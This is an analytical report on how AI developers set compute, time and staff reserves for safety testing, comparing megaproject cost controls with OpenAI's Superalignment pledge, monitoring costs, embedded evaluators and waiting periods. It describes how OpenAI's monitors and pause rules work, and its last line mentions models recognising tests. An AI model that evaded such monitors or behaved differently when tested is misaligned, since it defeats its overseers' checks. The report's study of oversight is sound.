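Planners set a contingency reserve using the costs of similar past projects. They choose how likely they want the budget to be sufficient, then set it at the amount that the same share of past projects stayed within. A P50 budget has a 50% chance of being enough, and a P80 budget has an 80% chance. The reserve is the difference between the chosen budget and the basic estimate.

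Suppose a developer has records of ten comparable training runs, which used 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 106, 110, 125, 140 and 190 percent of their estimated compute. The developer estimates that the next run will need 80 units of compute.

| Budget | Size | Reserve | Past runs it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 81.6 units | 1.6 units | 5 of 10 |
| P80 | 100 units | 20 units | 8 of 10 |
| P90 | 112 units | 32 units | 9 of 10 |
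| Worst past case | 152 units | 72 units | 10 of 10 |

A P50 budget is lower than the average cost, because a few large overruns pull the average up. The ten runs cost 115.8% of their estimates on average, which would be about 93 units here. A developer that gave every run a P50 budget would overspend by an average of about 11 units per run.

Giving every project a P80 budget ties up a lot of money or chips that most projects won't need. An organisation with many projects can instead give each one a smaller budget and keep a shared reserve, since the projects are unlikely to all overrun at once. If two runs have unrelated problems, both will exceed their P80 budgets only 4% of the time. But if the same faulty type of chip delays both, the figure could be as high as 20%.

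The same reserve also protects some kinds of project much better than others. In Flyvbjerg's records, a 50% reserve would have covered 98% of solar projects, 82% of IT projects and only 45% of nuclear power stations. If the remaining 18% of IT projects follow the fat-tailed curve described earlier, an IT budget would have to be about six times the estimate to have a 95% chance of being enough. Few managers would approve that, so a model programme that behaves like an IT project will probably have a reserve too small for the worst cases.

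#### When NASA ran out of slack

The Columbia accident inquiry documented that by December 2002 NASA had used up all the schedule reserve before its Node 2 deadline, and that managers reduced, skipped or deferred some tests to recover time.

All the flights leading up to Node 2 shared the same schedule slack, so early delays used up time that later flights might have needed for their own problems. Congress can add money to a reserve, but NASA could gain time only by moving the fixed date or by taking days from work it had already planned.

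### A compute budget with a 25% overrun

Consider a plan with 100 units of compute, of which 80 are for training, 10 for safety testing and 10 for contingency. The reserve covers a training overrun of up to 12.5%, which would have been enough for seven of the ten past runs. If the total is fixed and testing absorbs whatever the reserve can't cover, then

testing left = 10 − (80 × overrun − 10)

for overruns between 12.5% and 25%.

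| Training overrun | Extra compute needed | Taken from the reserve | Taken from testing | Testing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 15% | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 25% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a developer budgets 80 units for training, 10 for testing and 10 for a reserve, a 25% overrun on training would use up the reserve and the whole testing budget. Once the reserve is gone, each further percentage point of overrun removes 8% of the testing budget, because that budget is only an eighth the size of the training budget. A 40% overrun would leave the developer 12 units short even after cutting all testing.

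Managers have other ways to find the missing 10 units. They could buy or borrow them, which would raise the total to 110. They could push back the date; if the cluster supplies 10 units a week, one more week would supply enough for all the tests. Or they could stop training after 90 units, nine-tenths of the planned work, and use a scaling law to estimate what the last tenth would have added to the model.

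Even if managers split the shortage between training and testing in proportion to the original plan, testing would lose only 1.1 units, so the overrun doesn't force them to cancel the tests. The danger is that they won't decide what to cut until training has already used the compute and only the tests are left.

A large company's whole research budget has much more slack than this plan. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a 25% overrun on final training runs would have needed another 2.4% of its research compute. If that compute had been taken proportionally from every other activity, each would have lost less than 3% of its own.

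The result is very different if the whole overrun comes out of safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Taking 2.4% of all research compute from a safety allocation of that size would cut it by 40%. The figures come from two companies and two years, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the effect on safety depends more on which work loses compute than on the size of the overrun.

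### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that.

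The team instead got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but company leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

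OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total at the end. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still planned to keep the promise.

The pledge was also for a share of only the compute OpenAI had already secured. Epoch AI estimates that the company's chip fleet nearly quadrupled in 2024, so a fifth of the fleet at the end of 2023 would have been 5.3% of the fleet a year later. If the team received 5% a year instead, its share would have fallen to 1.3%. These figures are rough because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Any future promise of a minimum safety share would need to state which total it applies to.

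OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but has since said it still upholds the commitment. That claim would be easier to defend if the 20% covered safety work elsewhere in the company, but the original announcement presented the compute and the new team together.

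This is the best public evidence that AI safety work can lose a competition for compute. The pledge also tells outsiders what the company had intended to provide, which they usually can't know. But the evidence doesn't show that an expensive or late training run caused the shortage. Five sources said the problem became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who then returned as chief executive. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

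Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by stressing rigorous testing of the models the company was developing. OpenAI might therefore have spent less on long-term alignment research and more on evaluation. Without figures for both, outsiders can't tell whether total safety investment fell.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publicly report three things, including compute allocation. The company plans to let independent evaluators working inside Anthropic monitor such figures. Regular reports would be much more useful than the single week of data it has published, because if a large training run crowded out safety work, they would show safety compute falling during the run. An annual average could hide a shortage that lasted only a few weeks.

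### What monitoring costs

The cost of monitoring rises with the amount of work a developer monitors. OpenAI's system, described in August 2026, starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

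OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it covers all other tool use as well. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters.

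eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring, which is a misreading. If f is the fraction of a cluster's original work that consists of monitored inference, monitoring takes up

0.2f ÷ (1 + 0.2f)

of the new total. If all the work is monitored inference, this comes to 16.7%. If half of it is, the share is 9.1%, and if a tenth is, the share is 2%. Pretraining adds little to f, because most of its compute goes into adjusting the model. Reinforcement learning adds much more, because the model has to attempt so many tasks.

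Suppose half of the 80 training units in the earlier plan are monitored inference. Monitoring then costs 8 units. If the developer adds it after setting the budget, only 2 units of the reserve are left, enough to cover an overrun of little more than 2%. A 25% overrun would raise training to 100 units and monitoring to 10. Together they would exceed the whole plan by 10 units, even without any testing. A developer should therefore include monitoring in the basic estimate and keep the reserve for surprises.

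The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson linked the compute used for monitoring to internal research, and eWeek reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers directly. OpenAI must therefore buy more compute or leave its researchers with less. If monitoring takes compute from capability research, safety work is displacing capability work, which is the reverse of the usual worry. But safety researchers use the same clusters, so monitoring could also take compute from alignment experiments.

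### Scarce staff

A developer can't replace experienced safety researchers as quickly as it can rent chips. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said such resignations had decimated the group working on the safety of future, more capable systems.

A company short of compute may therefore lose staff as well. Researchers who can't run their experiments have less reason to stay, and more chips a year later won't bring them back. But the compute shortage was only one of several complaints at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo said he quit because he lost trust in its leaders.

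Automation makes some of this expertise scarcer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents working interactively with the company's staff ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the limit on what the agents could produce. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff built tools to help them keep track.

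Safety teams probably have the same problem. A company can run ten times as many automated tests by using more chips, but someone still has to decide whether a strange result is a fault in the test or a warning about the model. If the few people who can do this are busy fixing a late training run, safety work may slow down even though its compute budget hasn't been cut.

By contrast, Anthropic took a scarce resource from capability research when it transferred more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei announced the transfer in November 2026, and Rojas quotes his explanation that the company wanted to meet a "higher standard of safety".

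The transfer may have taken less from Anthropic's other work than it appears, because the company postponed its next pretraining run at the same time. Some of the people who would have worked on that run had less urgent work. If 100 people moved for only the six-week minimum delay, they would add 600 person-weeks of work, or about 12 person-years. If they stay after pretraining begins in January, the company will give up much more of their other work.

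Headcount is also a poor guide to how much people will achieve. At Crossrail, extra technicians couldn't speed up testing while they waited for equipment to test. Anthropic's new safety staff will need compute, test environments and experienced colleagues to direct them. Some of the staff already know how reinforcement learning works, which gives them an advantage over new recruits because many alignment problems arise during that training.

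### Money

Of money, chips and people, money is probably the least important limit for a rich developer in the short term. Even Anthropic's $146.6 billion cushion can't immediately buy a large cluster or an experienced research team. An overrun is more likely to take the chips or people that safety work needs this month than to leave the company unable to pay for that work.

This would change for a developer running out of cash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress among the conditions that can lead companies to take too little care. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in an accident, while a successful product might save it. It therefore has a reason to cut safety spending even if its managers fully understand the risk.

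Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages its spending this way can move resources quickly to a safety problem, but its published accounts won't show whether an overrun took money from safety.

### Who should give up compute?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how one developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a hypothetical 18-month period, from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms the best human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Safety research can therefore get a larger share only if capability research or customers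 get a smaller one.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later month less dangerous. If safety has a share s of the compute, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)

The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The square root gives extra compute diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples its compute but speeds up learning by only 36%.

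The model then adds up the danger in each month to get a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator tries to minimize P but won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The model assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute serving them, so customers can lose about 22% of that compute before reaching the limit.

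| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase in safety | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| More safety compute early on | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51% |

Customers lose the same total value under the second and third rules. Early safety spending works better because the knowledge it produces protects every later month. It also takes less value from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

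Capability research keeps its full share in this result. Slowing it would give safety research more time but also delay the better models that customers want. Halving its share would lengthen the 18 months to about 22. If customers' losses are limited to 11.5%, letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

The answer changes when capability research takes more than about 64% of compute. Cutting research then becomes the cheaper way to fund more safety work. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes compute for free users and for the company's own everyday use of its models, so research's true share could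 be below 64%. Capability research should also contribute if the regulator will accept much larger losses for customers.

#### Assumptions behind the 75% and 51%

These percentages follow from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50/5/45 split. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety is similar to the assumed 5%, but it is a share of research compute alone and is based on approximate labels for one week's work.

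Gan also assumed how effective safety research would be, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another judgement from the same example. The fall to 51% therefore isn't evidence that safety research works that well. The same approach reduces a starting risk of 25% to 14%. In both cases H falls by about half, because the assumptions about safety research are nearly the same.

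The results depend heavily on the main version's assumption that the danger ends after the 18 months, when AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, a constant increase in safety compute much like the one in the table leaves the risk at 99%. The model also has only one developer and includes rivals only as a limit on how long that developer can delay.

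There are no overruns in the model, and safety's share can never fall below 5%. But its formula gives a rough idea of what crowding out might do under the same assumptions. If safety research lost all its compute for the whole 18 months, learning would slow to half its original rate. By the end, each month would be about 2.2 times as dangerous as under the original split:

e^(0.0861 × 9) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.0861 is the model's monthly rate of learning, and the lost learning equals nine months of work at that rate. A real overrun would probably do less damage to this kind of research because it would be shorter. It could still eliminate the final tests of a particular AI model, which Gan doesn't include.

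### Reasons for safety spending to grow with training

Safety and training compete in these examples because the budgets are fixed. But the total can grow over several years, and a developer that spends more on training may have good reasons to spend more on safety too.

One reason is that customers may prefer safer models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". A business that lets an AI agent use its files has reason to care whether the agent will delete or leak them. As developers sell more agents, they could earn back more of what they spend on making them reliable.

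This incentive is much weaker when a model harms people who never bought it. Trout argues that markets and legal liability together encourage companies to prevent product accidents and manage small risks, but that market pressure does too little to make them guard against catastrophes that affect outsiders. A customer might choose the model that refuses fewer requests, even if that model also helps criminals attack someone else. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

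Liability could become a stronger incentive as companies grow, because they have more to lose. In the earlier example of a project that might cause $400 million in damage, a company with $40 million in assets that a court could seize would pay nothing for a safety test, while one with $200 million would pay up to $30 million.

But the possible damage may grow along with the company. If both grew tenfold, the company could still pay for only the same share of the harm. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance so that insurers would have their own reason to demand precautions. Even then, a court would need to trace the damage to a particular developer and hold it responsible.

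Large developers can also spread the cost of safety research over more products. A better method of detecting deception might cost a company $100 million to develop, whether it uses the method on one model or ten. But the research may also help competitors who paid nothing for it. Trout expects companies to spend too little on safety research for this reason, and because much of the cost comes before any benefit.

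Some safety work makes models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully can prevent harm and also make it more useful, so a company might pay for this work even if it cared only about sales. In Gan's model, a regulator who knew that safety research also advanced capability could reduce the risk by about five percentage points more without exceeding the limit on customers' losses. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous models, and the overlap lets a company count ordinary product development as safety spending.

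Monitoring is the clearest example of safety spending that can rise with training. If a developer monitors every run that uses tools, doubling that work roughly doubles the monitoring required. Spending on final tests and long-term alignment research does not automatically rise with the size of a run, so managers must decide those budgets separately.

Amodei now argues that investing in risk prevention isn't enough unless developers also slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Even a safety budget that doubles every year could fall behind if safety problems grow harder faster than that. More total compute also doesn't guarantee more for safety in any given quarter. OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests while its chip fleet was growing quickly.

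## Safeguards used on megaprojects and their counterparts in AI

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute, but nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Governments that fund large projects have a similar problem with the managers, and have tried rules that stop them from making certain decisions alone.

### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting means setting a budget from the outcomes of similar past projects, as in the earlier example of ten training runs. Planners can adjust the result if they have strong evidence that the new project is different, but each adjustment can reintroduce optimism bias.

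In 2003 the UK government made the method compulsory for transport projects above £5 million and for other large public projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with an earlier review of 50 public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Park also studied 68 American transport projects whose planners had not used the method. The British target was for 50% of projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. The American target was 70%, and 53% did.

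The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the benefit. The American projects had an average overrun of only 7.7% without the method, so other differences between the two British groups may explain much of the improvement. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American 70% standard, the British projects finished 4.7% under budget on average. That is about 12 percentage points better than the American projects, and a fairer estimate of the method's effect. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects and any that finished after 2018, such as Crossrail.

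Some of the improvement is automatic. If a planner raises an estimate from £100 million to £138 million and the project still costs £138 million, the overrun disappears without saving any money. But the government knows the likely cost when it approves the project. This helps safety, because managers don't have to cut tests to pay for an overrun that the budget already covers.

Researchers disagree about whether the method works when planners underestimate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg expected it to do little then. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method, thought it would help if an independent agency checked the forecasts. Park's results partly support Kahneman. The average overrun fell from 47% to 4% on conventionally funded projects but rose from 1% to 9% on privately financed ones, where investors have less reason to understate costs. However, the two private groups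 contained only 11 and 8 projects.

Planners can also undermine the method by submitting a lower estimate if they know that someone will add 40% to it. A large contingency may tempt managers to spend it because it is there. The past can be a poor guide too, as *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues from the case of a megaproject that faced a delay of at least nine years and had to be scaled back.

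#### A record of training runs

AI developers could build a similar record. Before each frontier run, a company would write down how much compute it expected to use, when it would finish and how many days testers would have. After release it would add the actual figures. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and these reports could include the comparison. A company worried about trade secrets could deposit its plan with an outside body and publish only the percentage differences.

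The main difficulty is the small number of runs. If the next run is as likely as any earlier one to have the largest overrun, the chance that it exceeds all n earlier runs is

1 ÷ (n + 1)

A developer would need at least nine comparable past runs to set a budget with a 90% chance of being enough, and 19 for a 95% chance. Few companies have that many, and older runs become less comparable as methods change. Companies could pool their records, much as Flyvbjerg's team collected confidential data from many organisations.

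The same approach could forecast how much of the planned testing time testers will get. Suppose a developer planned 30 days of testing for each of its last four models, and the testers got 12, 15, 18 and 21 days, an average of 55% of the planned time. If nothing else changed, the developer would have to schedule about 55 days for testers to get 30. But managers might treat the extra days as slack and cut even more time, so the developer would also need a rule about who can shorten the testing period.

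### Review after a large overrun

The US Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 forces the Pentagon to reconsider a major weapons programme when its cost per unit rises too far. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes two levels of breach.

| Breach | Rise over current estimate | Rise over original estimate | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|---|---|
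| Significant | 15% | 30% | Notify Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Cancel the programme, or certify that it should continue and explain the cause of the overrun |

Congress later added the comparison with the original estimate. It matters because managers can revise the current estimate after each overrun. If a programme's cost rises 24%, and then another 24% after managers revise the estimate, neither increase reaches the 25% threshold. But the total increase is 54% (1.24 × 1.24 = 1.54), which is a critical breach of the original estimate.

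The law rarely ends a programme. In *DOD Cost Overruns*, GAO director Sullivan (2011) counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. Of these breaches, 39 were critical, and 18 programmes had more than one breach. Sullivan named seven programmes that the Pentagon eventually cancelled, but only two of those cancellations followed a refusal to certify the programme.

The law might still deter overruns. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in that period to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, after Congress had made cancellation the default for critical breaches in 2009. But the count depends heavily on the rules, and it jumped from 7 in 2004 to 17 in 2005, when Congress began requiring comparison with original estimates. The law also covers only the largest category of programmes, so fewer breaches don't necessarily mean fewer overruns.

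Many reviews come too late to change much. Almost 40% of the breaches Sullivan studied occurred after the decision to start production, when managers have fewer options. Other reviews are triggered by false alarms. The Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer of them. That spread the development cost over about a fifth as many shells and caused a critical breach.

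#### Sentinel

The Air Force is developing the Sentinel missile to replace its land-based nuclear missiles, which entered service in 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the Air Force told Congress the expected cost per missile had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars. Six months later the Pentagon certified the programme, even though its estimated total cost was still $141 billion after changes to reduce it.

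This result was predictable. To certify a programme, the Pentagon has to find that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative exists and that managers can control it. US law requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 of these missiles, and the Air Force said it saw no viable way to keep the old ones in service for the long term. A company deciding whether its next flagship model was essential to its business would probably say yes too. A safety review should therefore check whether the remaining plan leaves enough time and compute for testing.

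The Sentinel review led the Pentagon to withdraw its approval for full development and the Air Force to start looking for a simpler design. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) describes the breach as a chance to fix problems with the design tools, performance requirements and launch site. But it also reports that the first flight is about four years late and that software development remains slower than expected.

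The Pentagon also withdrew the programme's approved cost estimates. The new figures were still not ready in September 2026 (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). On 5 December an official said that renewed approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). Congress has therefore gone more than two years without an approved estimate against which to measure further overruns.

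#### Stopping conditions for training runs

An AI developer could decide before a run begins what would trigger a review and who could let the run continue. A threshold of 25% would be far too high, since an overrun of that size left no compute for testing in the earlier 100-unit plan. A 5% overrun would have used only 4 of the 10 units in reserve, so managers could act before training took any compute from testing.

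Developers can also set conditions based on how dangerous a model is, as OpenAI did with its rule for models that reach the "Critical" level. But the company can rewrite such rules. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security requirements, a change it called minor, about a week before announcing that it had put protections at that level in place. In 2026 it dropped a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee suitable protections in advance, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Under the new policy, the company will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

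Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a "living document" that changes as the company learns more. That is reasonable for a young technology, since an early rule may measure the wrong thing. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", but concedes that this is better than pretending the old commitments were working.

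Nunn-McCurdy measures cost growth against an original estimate, which suggests a compromise. A developer could change its safety policy at any time, but the version in force at the start of a run would apply until that model's release. The developer would have to publish and explain any exception. It could then learn from experience without weakening the requirements for a model it had almost finished.

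A law would be harder for a company to rewrite. Anthropic has pitched one to Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Requiring the risk to be imminent could create the same problem as a late cost review, because by then the developer may already have been using the model internally for weeks.

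### Testers who don't report to the project manager

A manager who controls the testers can shorten their work or soften their conclusions. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, avoids this because its director answers to the Secretary of Defense instead of to programme managers. The best evidence that this helps is that operational tests have found serious faults that developmental tests missed. But the office could not stop the Pentagon from buying F-35s long before testing ended.

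The testing office's independence from programme managers also did not protect it from the Secretary of Defense. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. It previously had 94 staff, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. The military services still test their own weapons.

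According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026. The land warfare unit went from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber unit lost one of its ten.

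GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO assessed the quality of oversight, and it is too early to know whether more faulty weapons will reach troops. Researchers could eventually compare the programmes that left the list with those that stayed, though the office may have dropped the ones it considered least risky, which would skew the comparison.

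#### Evaluators inside AI companies

The nearest AI counterpart is the embedded evaluator, who works for an outside organisation but has roughly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Their job is to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to accept them.

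Continuous access would solve several problems that outside testers have had. They could start before a near-final model existed and would already know the company's systems when one arrived. They could also see the original schedule, so they would know if managers had cut the testing period.

A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Bot Mutiny notes that the companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator could still worry about losing next year's contract after a harsh report. A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting fees from all developers and choosing the evaluators itself.

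The cuts at DOT&E suggest that a law guaranteeing evaluators access should also address how many evaluators there are. Otherwise, two people could be left to oversee a company with thousands of employees. GAO raised a similar issue when it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the test office to oversee programmes outside the largest category.

### Reserves and test periods that managers can't spend

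A reserve protects testing only if a team that falls behind schedule can't use it to catch up. One way to prevent this is to have someone outside the project control the reserve and release it only for the agreed purpose. The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. NASA's lost schedule slack and the Superalignment team's missing compute show how easily unprotected resources disappear, but not that formal protection would have worked.

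Reserving chips and time for testing can also be wasteful. The chips may sit idle until a test starts, and a fixed test period may continue after testers have finished. A developer can limit the waste by using the reserved chips for jobs that it can interrupt at short notice.

#### Minimum compute shares

A minimum share would reserve a percentage of compute for safety work. One advantage over a fixed amount is that the safety budget grows when training overruns. If safety must receive at least 10% of the combined total for training and safety, then

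minimum safety compute = training compute ÷ 9

With 80 units of training, the minimum is 8.9 units. If training grows to 100 units, the minimum rises to 11.1, so an overrun adds safety work instead of using up the testing budget. The rule would have to apply over weeks, since an annual target could hide a shortage during a large run. Gan's model suggests that extra compute does more good early on, so the best minimum might start high and fall later.

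The most serious objection is that companies would relabel ordinary work as safety. Suppose a law required companies to use 10% of their research compute for safety, and one was using 6%, as Anthropic estimated it did for one week in July 2026. That company could reach 10% by reclassifying some of its instruction-following training, without running any extra tests. A narrower definition, such as only evaluation and monitoring, would make this harder but might draw resources away from alignment research. Embedded evaluators could check a sample of jobs to see what they were for.

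#### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. Nobody could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models during that period, and a government agency could extend it substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment.

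A waiting period gives testers a minimum amount of time even if training finishes late, because it starts only once the model exists. If one round of testing takes seven days, as in the earlier example, testers could complete two rounds in 14 days and 8 to 12 rounds in 60 to 90 days. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months, which a 14-day wait would miss.

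The proposal restricts only one use of the model. It would not by itself delay a release, and it would protect testing only if the law also required a developer to test during the wait. A developer could also avoid the restriction by releasing many small improvements, none of which was "significantly greater" than the last.

The cost depends on how much the new model would have accelerated research. If a wait lasts w days, each generation arrives later by

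w × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

This assumes that the company continues its research with the older model and that each generation takes longer to develop than the wait lasts. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a 14-day wait delays the next generation by about 1.3 days. If it would have doubled the speed, the delay is 7 days, for a total of four weeks over four such generations. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes modestly to research and more as AI takes over, which is also when hidden flaws in a model could do the most damage to its successors.

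### Objections to the AI safeguards

These safeguards could be harder on smaller companies. A minimum share scales with a company's budget, but a good set of tests may cost about the same for everyone. If an evaluation team cost $10 million a year, that would equal 7% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute and 0.2% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. A small company with one important model would also have less other work to do while it waited. Lawmakers could exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier, though a cheap model can still become dangerous.

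Developers also worry about losing ground to competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the weaker 2026 policy by arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were "blazing ahead". A law that bound every US developer would remove much of this problem at home, but it would not cover Chinese companies. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but still supports waiting periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

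The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, complains instead that the measures are too weak. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and calls waiting periods promising, but wants longer ones. The group modelled how much waiting periods of different lengths would delay two milestones. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
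|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

For the longer period, the rule in the model begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. These assumptions are generous, so a real law would probably cause less delay. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

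Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. He also prefers limits on research compute to rules that block a model at a certain danger threshold, because he doubts anyone can yet judge those thresholds reliably.

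This objection is strong if the aim is to postpone superintelligent AI, because a wait of 60 or 90 days can't replace years of research. It is weaker if the aim is to stop a late project from using up the time set aside for testing, since even 14 guaranteed days would be more than four times what Apollo had with Astra. But more time alone wouldn't stop models from recognising tests.
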